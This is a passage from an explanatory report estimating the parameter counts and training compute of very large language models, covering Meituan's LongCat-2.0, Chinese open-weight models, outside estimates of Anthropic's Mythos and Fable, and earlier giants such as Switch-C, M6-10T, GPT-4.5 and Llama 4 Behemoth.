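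The card also says that pre-training took millions of accelerator-days (an accelerator-day is one chip working for one day). If it took two million, 10²⁵ operations works out to about 58 trillion useful operations per second per chip, and a higher total would mean a lower rate. That is well below what Nvidia's data-centre chips usually sustain in training. Meituan seems to have made up for slow or poorly used chips by using very many of them, training for a long time, or both.

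LongCat-2.0 also has parameters outside its experts, with 135 billion of its 1.6 trillion in what Meituan calls N-gram embeddings. An ordinary embedding table stores a list of numbers for each token. An N-gram table also stores lists for short sequences of tokens, such as "New York". The model looks up only the entries it needs, which takes almost no arithmetic. Meituan argues that once a mixture of experts is sparse enough, putting some extra parameters in such a table improves the model more than adding experts. Two models with the same total may therefore divide their parameters differently between experts and embeddings.

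For long texts LongCat-2.0 uses a modified form of the sparse attention that DeepSeek introduced with V3.2. DeepSeek's index scores every earlier token separately, and the tokens it chooses may be scattered across memory, which makes them slow to read. Meituan made three changes:

- Part of each selection consists of neighbouring tokens, which the chip can read in one sweep.
- Two successive layers share one index, because the tokens that matter to one layer usually matter to the next.
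- The index first scores whole blocks roughly, then examines individual tokens only in the best ones.

### The Chinese models compared

The models below with more than a trillion parameters use between 2.4 and 4.0 per cent of them on each token. If ByteDance's model reaches 10 trillion parameters and stays within that range, it will use between 240 billion and 400 billion on each token, more than any of the others. Alibaba also has a newer model than Qwen3.8-Max, called Qwen4 Max. Artificial Analysis had tested it by 5 December, according to IT Home, which does not give the model's size.

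| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Date in 2026 | Status on 5 December | Source of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | April | weights published | developer's technical report |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 5.4% | June | weights published | press report of the open release |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | 3.0% | 30 June | weights published | developer's model card |
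| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 July | weights published | technical report, confirmed from the published design |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | 3 August | weights published; 5 to 10 trillion planned for later generations | model card, consistent with the published design; the plan comes from the company |
| ByteDance, unnamed | up to 10 trillion | not disclosed | unknown | reported 7 August | reportedly in pre-training | unnamed people quoted in the press |
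| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 2.4% | 3 December | on sale; weights promised | company announcement |

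## Anthropic's Mythos and estimates of its size

The Financial Times compared ByteDance's reported model with Mythos, the most capable series of models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, so every figure for the size of Mythos is an outsider's estimate or a rumour. These figures range from about 3.5 trillion to 10 trillion.

### From restricted preview to version 5.2

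The public first learned of Mythos by accident. *Claude Mythos 5 Review* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports that on 26 March 2026 the security researcher Roy Paz found about 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents on a misconfigured server. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) called the preview the company's most capable model to date and described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Because the model was also unusually good at hacking, Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software.

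On 9 June Anthropic launched the next version under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5. Mythos 5, which had some of Fable's safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted partners at the same price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Version 5.2 of both followed on 9 November.

Fable 5 was public, so Chinese labs could measure their models against it, and both Moonshot and Alibaba did so with their summer flagships. Commentators also linked Mythos's abilities to its size, as in the title of AlgeriaTech's *A New Scaling Tier for Frontier Models*. But better data or training methods can also produce a sudden improvement, so the jump in scores is weak evidence that Mythos is very large.

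### Two sizes for one model

The Financial Times article included industry estimates of about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5. iFeng Tech's summary of the article does not name who made either estimate or explain how they were made.

The two estimates cannot both be right. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models, Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5", and therefore the same number of parameters. The extra safeguards are separate classifiers that detect risky requests, and they could not account for a difference of 3 trillion parameters.

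Price does not explain the difference either, since the two models cost the same. Perhaps whoever made the estimates assumed that Fable was smaller than Mythos, as a company's more widely available model often is. The system card had been public for almost two months when the Financial Times published its story.

### The rumour of 10 trillion

A higher figure, 10 trillion parameters, had circulated since the spring. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* traces it to the website Geeky Gadgets, which reported that Anthropic had unveiled a model of that size called Claude Mythos 5. AInauten found no announcement, press release or technical paper from Anthropic to support this.

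Other sites repeated the number anyway. On 8 April, Paramkusham put it in the headline of a review of "Claude Mythos 5". Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview the day before, and did not launch a model called Mythos 5 until two months later. AlgeriaTech, citing unnamed "independent researchers", added that 800 billion to 1.2 trillion of the 10 trillion parameters were active. That would be 8 to 12 per cent of the total, compared with 2.4 to 4.0 per cent in the large Chinese models whose sizes are public.

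The leak established that Mythos existed, but the parameter count reached the public through articles that got the model's name wrong. The number may have come from an internal document, which could be excellent evidence, or from somebody's guess.

Executives' remarks have a different weakness. Executives know how large their own models are, but they choose what to reveal, and their figures are often for unfinished models, such as Elon Musk's 6 trillion parameters for a future Grok and Alibaba's 5 to 10 trillion for later versions of Qwen. When they talk about a competitor's model, they may be guessing like everyone else.

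### Estimates from price and speed

Generating text should take longer or cost more with a model that has more active parameters, so an outsider can try to work backwards:

1. Measure how fast the model generates tokens, or look up the price.
2. Assume which chips the company uses, how much of their capacity it manages to use and how many bits it stores per parameter. An estimate from price also needs an assumption about the profit margin.
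3. Calculate how many active parameters would produce that speed or cost.
4. Guess what share of the parameters is active, and divide by it to get the total.

The last two steps can magnify a small mistake in the second. To see how much, suppose that Anthropic charged the same price per active parameter as one of the Chinese companies whose model sizes are public. Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens would then imply the following:

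| Model used for comparison | Output price per million tokens | Active parameters | Active parameters implied for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 104 billion | about 350 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $6 | 95 billion | about 790 billion |
| MiniMax M4 | $3.10 | 66 billion | about 1.1 trillion |

The estimates of Fable 5's active parameters differ by a factor of three. If between 2.4 and 4.0 per cent of its parameters are active, the total is between 9 trillion and 44 trillion. All of these figures are probably too high, because Anthropic can charge more for a stronger model. A more careful estimate would start from the cost of the chips instead, but the profit margin would still be a guess.

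Anthropic's pricing shows another problem with estimating a model's size from its speed or price. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), customers can pay twice the normal price for a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. An estimate based on that speed would make the model less than half as large in fast mode, while one based on price would make it twice as large. Companies can usually speed up a model without changing its parameter count by having each group of chips serve fewer people at once, which costs more per token.

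Experienced estimators allow for a wide margin of error. Alan D. Thompson, who maintains a large table of model sizes, says that an estimate of 2 trillion parameters in it means roughly 1 to 3 trillion. He also cites Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who put OpenAI's o1 at about 200 billion parameters and warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Thompson had reached the same figure, but estimators who make similar assumptions about chips and prices can make the same error.

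### An estimate from rare facts

Li's test of obscure facts avoids assumptions about chips and prices. It also provides a published estimate for Fable 5, with an error range.

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, from common knowledge to details such as the founding dates of obscure institutions or the work of little-known computer scientists. He tested 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and plotted their scores against their sizes. Scores rose by about 15.9 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size.

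Fable 5 answered 80.5 per cent correctly, after Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions. On his line, that score corresponds to about 3.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The interval includes the Financial Times's figures of 5 and 8 trillion and the rumoured 10 trillion. It also includes Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion, so Li's test cannot show that Fable 5 is larger than the biggest Chinese model with public weights.

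The interval is wide because a small change in score means a large change in estimated size. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points, so 5 points correspond to a factor of about two (10<sup>5/15.9</sup> ≈ 2.1). A model that could have answered another 5% of the questions but declined to would therefore appear about half its real size.

This happens in practice, especially with Claude models. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the decline to refusals rather than to Anthropic shrinking the model. The later versions refused to answer far more often, and the test counts a refusal as not knowing the answer. He therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower limits.

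The test did reasonably well on MiniMax M3, which Li treated as a closed model. He estimated 313 billion parameters, and the published weights have 428 billion. Fable 5 is harder to estimate because the top of the line depends on only two sizes of open model in his sample, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and he had to extend it past them without any known models to check it against. Li acknowledges that the real uncertainty there is wider than the calculated interval.

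The method also depends heavily on how the answers are scored, as Benjamin and Lawrence found when they reran the first version of the study. That version took off a point for each wrong answer. According to the paper, a model's score at any level could fall below zero, but Li's code raised negative scores to zero. Small models guess a lot, so this floor helped them most. It raised the average score of models below 1 billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, and that of models above 500 billion only from 0.51 to 0.57.

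Because the gap between small and large models was artificially narrow, each extra point appeared to require a much bigger increase in size. When Li extended the line to the best closed models, it gave very high size estimates. Benjamin and Lawrence removed the floor and 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. They took the lower figure as a sign of how easily the result could change, not as the model's true size.

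Li then revised the paper and stopped penalising wrong answers. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, about half the first figure and three times the second. The 3.5 trillion estimate for Fable 5 comes from this version. It is the best-documented figure for Fable or Mythos, but it is only good enough to suggest a model somewhere in the trillions.

Combining the rare-fact test with an estimate from price might narrow the range, as Li suggests, but the two methods have sometimes produced very different estimates. The first version of his study estimated o1 at 3.5 trillion parameters, more than 17 times Erdil's estimate.

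### Kaplan's statement about training compute

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay on how AI companies could agree to limit the pace of progress. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them considerably fewer, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability.

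Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier, according to Jiqizhixin's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong that the figure covers post-training as well as pre-training.

Anthropic had a political reason to publish this. AI laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for regulation, and since June the company has argued for lowering it to 10²⁵. Disclosing that powerful models fall below the present threshold helps its case. But McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure would weaken Anthropic's competitive position somewhat, according to IT Home's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

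It might seem that a model trained with so little computation could not have 8 trillion parameters. But only the active parameters count towards training compute. If Mythos had 8 trillion parameters and used the same share of them as Kimi K3, about 300 billion would be active. The number of tokens it could process within 10²⁶ operations is then:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 300\ \text{billion}} \approx 56\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

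This is more than the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V4-Pro or the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Even if post-training took another 20 per cent on top of pre-training, as reinforcement learning did for MiniMax M4, there would be enough left for about 46 trillion. The same calculation gives very different results for other designs:

| Hypothetical design | Active parameters | Tokens possible within 10²⁶ operations |
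|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion parameters, K3's proportions | 187 billion | 89 trillion |
| 8 trillion parameters, K3's proportions | 300 billion | 56 trillion |
| 10 trillion parameters, with the rumoured active share | about 1 trillion | 17 trillion |
| 8 trillion parameters, dense | 8 trillion | 2 trillion |

Kaplan's limit would make a dense model of 8 trillion parameters very unlikely, because 2 trillion tokens is far too little text for a model that size. It would also make the rumoured 10-trillion design look doubtful, since 17 trillion tokens is about half what Chinese labs have used for much smaller models. Both Financial Times figures would remain possible.

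The limit may not apply to Mythos. Kaplan wrote about "most" Claude models, and in 2026 Anthropic released more models in its smaller Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines than in the Mythos series, so his statement could be true even if every version of Mythos exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov read it this way in a reply to backslashN. He thought that several Opus 4 models were probably below the limit and that Mythos and Fable could be above it. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a figure Nesov used as an example, every token count in the table would triple.

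Nesov also lowered his estimate for the Opus 4 models after Kaplan's post. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in all, which takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. His new estimate was about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. To make the smaller model fit Anthropic's prices, he also had to assume that the company used its chips at about 40 per cent of their capacity, rather than the 60 to 70 per cent he had assumed before.

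His revised figure does not determine the total parameter count. If an Opus 4 model has eight total parameters for every active one, a ratio Nesov uses in his reasoning, 450 billion active parameters imply 3.6 trillion in total. K3's ratio would imply 12 trillion. Kaplan's statement therefore gave Nesov good reason to change his estimate of the training compute, but little evidence about the model's total parameter count.

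Kaplan also published Anthropic's pre-training losses. Jiqizhixin reads 0.250 from his chart for both Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. The equal losses suggest that Mythos Preview and Fable 5 may share a pre-trained model, though two different models can reach the same loss. Fable 5.2's lower loss could come from a larger model, longer training or better data. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is the original Fable 5 with more training.

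### What "close to the size of Mythos" can mean

Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026), which relays the Financial Times report, states that ByteDance's 10-trillion-parameter model "could be close to the size" of Mythos. Even by the original article's estimates, "close" is loose. Ten trillion is a quarter more than the 8 trillion given for Mythos 5 and twice the 5 trillion given for Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5.

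The two August reports put ByteDance's model at between 5 and 10 trillion parameters. Li's interval for Fable 5, and therefore for Mythos 5, runs from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, so ByteDance's model could have anywhere from fewer than half as many parameters as Mythos 5 to about nine times as many.

The comparison makes more sense as a description of ByteDance's ambition. People in the industry believe Mythos has between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, and ByteDance was reportedly building a model in that range. Its managers probably don't know the size of Mythos either. If they chose their target to match it, they may have relied on the same guesses as the press.

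## Earlier models that were very large for their time

Alibaba trained a 10-trillion-parameter model in 2021, five years before the reports about ByteDance. Alibaba used less than a fiftieth of the computation that Moonshot later used to train Kimi K2, and tested only how well the model predicted its training material. Two large models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had far more training but still disappointed. Less than seven weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from its developer service. Meta never released Behemoth.

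### Switch Transformer and WuDao 2.0

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, January 2021) described Switch-C, a Google model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The researchers wanted to find out whether extra parameters improve a model when the amount of computation per token stays the same. They used a mixture of experts with a simpler router that sends each token to only one expert. Earlier researchers had sent each token to at least two, believing that a router could not learn without comparing them.

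Every layer of Switch-C has 2,048 experts of about 26 million parameters each. Its published dimensions imply that a token uses at most about a billion parameters, or 0.06 per cent of the total. In the large Chinese models of 2026, the share is 2.4 to 4.0 per cent. Switch-C has 140 times as many parameters as T5-XXL, an earlier dense model from Google, but does a seventh of the arithmetic on each piece of text.

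The extra parameters did help with prediction. With the same computing power, Switch-C reached a given error four times as fast as T5-XXL. But Google also trained Switch-XXL, which has a quarter of Switch-C's parameters and does as much arithmetic per token as T5-XXL:

| | T5-XXL | Switch-XXL | Switch-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 11 billion | 395 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Operations per sequence | 6.3 trillion | 6.3 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
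| Prediction error after 500,000 steps (lower is better) | 1.095 | 1.008 | 1.043 |

Switch-XXL also did better than Switch-C at answering questions about a passage of text, scoring 89.6 points against 87.7. Fedus and colleagues called this a sign of a "poorly understood dependence" between parameters, arithmetic per token and performance after fine-tuning. The most likely cause of Switch-C's lower score is that it does too little arithmetic per token, but the models also differ in width and number of layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of arithmetic.

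Extra parameters seemed to help more with facts than with reasoning. Switch-XXL, trained on about half as much text as T5-XXL, beat it on three tests of factual knowledge, including TriviaQA (47.5 against 42.9). It scored lower on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (87.5 against 89.3). This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's later finding that inactive experts still add to the number of facts a model can store.

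Google published the weights, and mixtures of experts later became the usual design for very large models. Developers now run more experts on each token, though. Kimi K3, for example, uses 16 per layer.

Switch-C held the size record for less than five months. On 1 June 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-funded institute, announced WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) presented it as breaking Google's record. In *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, Du (2021) wrote that senior members of the lab believed they were in a race to train the model with the most parameters.

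Jie Tang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, led the work on WuDao, according to the university's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*. Feng's *US-China tech war* reports that more than 100 scientists took part and that the model could hold conversations, write poems, interpret pictures and produce recipes. None of this shows how well WuDao did these tasks, and the parameter count alone doesn't show whether it, like Switch-C, did too little arithmetic per token. Alibaba took the record four months later with a model almost six times as large.

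### Alibaba's M6-10T

Alibaba trained a 1-trillion-parameter model in spring 2021 on 480 Nvidia V100 chips. In *M6-T*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) divided the model's experts into groups, each with its own router, so that every token went to one expert per group. They also limited how many tokens each expert could process and let any excess tokens skip that expert, which kept the amount of arithmetic roughly constant as the number of groups grew.

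*M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, October 2021) describes a model ten times as large, built with the same approach on 512 chips. The model has 48 layers, each with 10,240 experts of 20.4 million parameters, for a total of 10.05 trillion parameters.

The main difficulty was memory. With 32 gigabytes each, 512 V100s hold about 16 terabytes, while 10 trillion parameters take up 20 terabytes at 16 bits each. Training needs still more room for the calculated changes to each parameter. Alibaba's engineers therefore trained the model in two stages, a method they called "Pseudo-to-Real":

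1. **Shared weights.** All 48 layers used the same set of weights. Data still passed through 48 layers, but the model had only about 209 billion distinct parameters, few enough to fit on 256 chips. A training step took 14 seconds.
2. **Separate weights.** The engineers copied the shared layer into each of the 48 positions. At that moment the larger model produced exactly the same output as the smaller one. Training then adjusted each copy separately.

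To decide when to switch, they proposed periodically trying the second stage for about half an hour, then going back and continuing the first stage for the same time. They would switch once separate weights reduced the error faster.

The second stage was slow because many of the weights had to stay in the servers' ordinary memory and be copied to the chips when needed. The engineers kept as many weights as they could on the chips, which nearly halved the time per step in a test on a 78-billion-parameter model. M6-10T still took about 180 seconds per step.

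The full run took about ten days and 15,000 steps. Given the two step times, the layers must have shared weights for roughly the first 11,000 steps. M6-10T therefore had 10 trillion independent parameters for only the last 4,000 or so, and its 48 layers were identical when those steps began.

The training data came from M6-Corpus, which *M6* (2021) describes as a Chinese collection of more than 1.9 terabytes of images and 292 gigabytes of text. Each chip processed eight examples per step. If an example contained 512 tokens, as in the team's smaller tests, the run covered about 20 billion tokens. A V100 can perform at most about 125 trillion operations per second, so the run's 512 chips could not have done more than 5.5 × 10²² operations in ten days.

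| | M6-10T (2021) | Kimi K2 (2025) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 10 trillion | 1.04 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Training tokens | about 20 billion (estimate) | 15.5 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 0.002 | 15 | 21 |
| Pre-training operations | below 5.5 × 10²² | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |

These differences are enough to explain why M6-10T lacked the abilities of much smaller later models. It was trained on about one token for every 500 parameters, far too few to make use of its capacity. It also had no post-training, and Lin and colleagues expected a model of this size to be hard to fine-tune.

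The M6-10T paper reports only how well the model predicted material from M6-Corpus. M6-10T did much better than a 10-trillion-parameter model trained for the same length of time without the shared stage, and better than the 1-trillion-parameter model after training on the same number of examples. The paper leaves open whether it would be better at useful tasks.

In their tests, a smaller version with 1.4 billion parameters, trained in the same two stages, predicted Wikipedia articles hardly better than their ordinary 350-million-parameter model (a perplexity of 16.52 against 16.59, where lower is better) and was slightly worse at summarising news. They attributed the summarising result to fine-tuning rather than to the two-stage method.

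Alibaba's M6-10T project aimed to make training cheaper, not to produce a good assistant. It showed that a company could train a 10-trillion-parameter model on a modest cluster, though only briefly. For Qwen3-Max, its 2025 flagship, Alibaba used about a tenth as many parameters and roughly 1,800 times as many training tokens.

### OpenAI's GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and called it its largest model yet, without giving a parameter count. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described the model as the next order of magnitude in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*. In a later talk about the training, OpenAI staff said that a full version number stands for a hundredfold increase in compute, and that they had aimed for a tenfold increase over GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so they trained the model across several,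 according to the notes on the talk in *GPT 4.5*.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
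| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, but o3-mini was far better at mathematics and fixing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

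GPT-4.5 was also very expensive for developers, who paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times as much as for GPT-4o. At launch, OpenAI was unsure whether it would keep offering them the model in the long term. On 14 April it told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 on 14 July and recommended GPT-4.1 instead, according to a user's post on its developer forum. Paying ChatGPT users kept access until 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI had given limited usage as the reason for retiring the model in its *Model Release Notes*.

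High serving cost was therefore one cause of the withdrawal, and a change in OpenAI's training methods was another. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning then let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. The saving is a rough estimate and depends on the test.

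OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because experiments are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and OpenAI had strong competitors and limited post-training data. OpenAI instead concentrated on a smaller model, GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, including programming and search.

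A shortage of suitable data may also have contributed. In the talk, OpenAI staff said that with GPT-4.5 they had become "much more data bound" in some respects, whereas computing power had been the main limit up to GPT-4. M6-10T's problem was different, since Alibaba stopped training it after ten days with most of its options for further training unused.

OpenAI's staff did not regard the model as a failure of scaling. Chen told Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 performed as OpenAI had predicted from earlier models, with "the same returns". He said the larger model had much more knowledge of the world, which reasoning models need to build on. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5 per cent correctly, compared with 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o. Chen also said people preferred it to GPT-4o about 60 per cent of the time for everyday use and almost 70 per cent for knowledge work.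 The launch post gives somewhat lower figures, between 57 and 63 per cent in three categories.

Some customers thought GPT-4.5's extra scale was worth having. When OpenAI went ahead with removing the model from its API, Ben Hyak, co-founder of the software company Raindrop.AI, said he used GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3 most, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API*.

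If Chen is right, *GPT 4.5* goes too far in calling the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", since scaling laws predict a model's error, not whether customers will pay ten times as much for the improvement. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) more accurately describes diminishing returns from pre-training and a move towards reasoning. Even if every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the last.

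### Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta promoted Behemoth when it released the smaller Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, according to Okoone's *Meta delays the launch of llama 4 behemoth*. It has fewer total parameters than Kimi K3 but uses 2.8 times as many on each token. Meta said Behemoth beat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on certain tests.

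Meta originally planned to release Behemoth in April 2025, at its first Llama developer conference, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. It moved the date to June, and in mid-May the Wall Street Journal reported a further delay to "fall or later". Nusca (2025) notes in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

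The newspaper's unnamed sources said Meta delayed the model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release and staff worried that it would not live up to Meta's public claims, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025). PYMNTS's *Meta Delays ‘Behemoth’ AI Model; Business Impact May Be Muted* reports that training problems had made the model less effective and that Meta was considering changes to the leadership of its AI product group. By July, the research firm SemiAnalysis was calling Behemoth an "epic fail" in *Meta Superintelligence*, though it expected Meta to recover.

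Too little computation is an unlikely explanation. About 14 per cent of Behemoth's parameters were active, a much higher share than in any of the large Chinese models. Epoch AI lists it among the models trained with more than three times GPT-4's compute, but also says it did not clearly outperform the best competing models. Meta's claim could still be true, because a model can outperform others on selected tests without being the best overall.

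The reported lack of improvement could have come from poor data, a fault in pre-training or weak post-training, and the press accounts do not distinguish among these causes. The move to reasoning models probably made the problem worse by raising the standard Behemoth had to meet. The cost of serving a model with so many active parameters may also have mattered, but the sources did not mention it.

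Meta then changed direction and, in April 2026, launched Muse Spark, a reasoning model and the first of a new family (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). The open-weight version that followed in October has 816 billion parameters (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*), about two-fifths as many as Behemoth.

### Which problems could recur at 10 trillion parameters

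A serious developer would be unlikely to train a model on as little data as Alibaba used for M6-10T in 2021. Chinese labs now routinely pre-train on more than 30 trillion tokens, over a thousand times as many. A 10-trillion-parameter model could also do far more computation per token than Switch-C. If it activated the same share of its parameters as today's large Chinese models, it would use 240 to 400 billion parameters on each token, compared with about a billion in Switch-C.

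Labs could still run short of good data, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. DeepSeek trained both of its V4 models on about the same amount of text, so the larger one had far less text per parameter. ByteDance's founder has said that limited pre-training data is the problem that most needs attention.

Post-training methods are much better now than when Meta was working on Behemoth. MiniMax has applied large-scale reinforcement learning to M4, but M4 has only 66 billion active parameters. Experiments on a model with several times as many would be slower and more expensive. Epoch AI thinks the same difficulty kept OpenAI from turning GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model. ByteDance has also ruled out the shortcut of training on its rivals' outputs. And it could run into faults in pre-training, as it did with a much smaller Doubao model in 2025.

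Serving cost is the problem most likely to recur. ByteDance's reported model would need between 2.3 and 3.8 times as much arithmetic per token as K3, and 3.6 times as much memory for its weights at the same precision. A company can avoid some of this cost by using its largest model mainly to train smaller ones, but in the one early test with published figures, the smaller models kept only about 30 per cent of the improvement in quality. In that test, Fedus and colleagues distilled large mixtures of experts into dense models up to 99 per cent smaller.

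Developers were unprepared for the move to reasoning models. They now plan for it from the start, but another new method could still catch them unprepared. A lab has to settle most of a model's design before months of pre-training, and in that time a competitor with a smaller model can try new ideas more quickly.

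## What a 10-trillion-parameter model would take to train and run

ByteDance has not disclosed its model's active parameter count or the number of training tokens, so any estimate of the computation it needs has to use figures from other models. If it activated the same share of its parameters as Kimi K3, a 10-trillion-parameter model would use about 375 billion parameters on each token. Pre-training it would take roughly 11 to 45 times as much computation as pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro or Meituan's LongCat-2.0. ByteDance can afford that, but it is less clear whether it has enough fast chips in one place or enough good data.

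### Training compute

The range comes mostly from the amount of data. Fifty trillion tokens would be a moderate step up from the 33 to 36 trillion that Chinese labs have used for recent large models. Zhu Wenjia of Seed has mentioned 200 trillion as a possible figure for the leading American labs. That would give the model 20 tokens per parameter, about the same as V4-Pro, while 50 trillion would give it only 5. The usual rule of 6 operations per active parameter per token then gives:

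- 6 × 375 billion × 50 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations
- 6 × 375 billion × 200 trillion = 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations

Even the smaller run would exceed the 10²⁶ operations that, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below.

Nvidia's H100, the usual basis for comparison, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is 40 per cent of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate one chip performs about 4.1 × 10²¹ useful operations in 120 days, so the smaller run would need about 27,000 chips and the larger one about 108,500. The Financial Times's sources spoke of three to six months. A three-month run would need a third more chips than a 120-day run, and a six-month run a third fewer.

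A different active share changes the answer in direct proportion:

| Active share, borrowed from | Active parameters | Chips for 50 trillion tokens | Chips for 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (MiniMax M4) | 240 billion | 17,000 | 69,000 |
| 3.75% (Kimi K3) | 375 billion | 27,000 | 108,500 |
| 4.0% (Qwen3.8-Max) | 400 billion | 29,000 | 116,000 |
| 14.4% (Llama 4 Behemoth) | 1.44 trillion | 104,000 | 417,000 |

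The type of chip matters too. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at 0.76 times the speed of an H100 and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5 times. The first three rows below assume 40 per cent of each chip's peak speed. The last row uses the rate calculated earlier for Meituan's unnamed chips, assuming LongCat-2.0 took two million accelerator-days.

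| Chip | Useful operations per second | Chips for 50 trillion tokens | Chips for 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 10¹⁵ | 11,000 | 43,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 27,000 | 108,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 36,000 | 143,000 |
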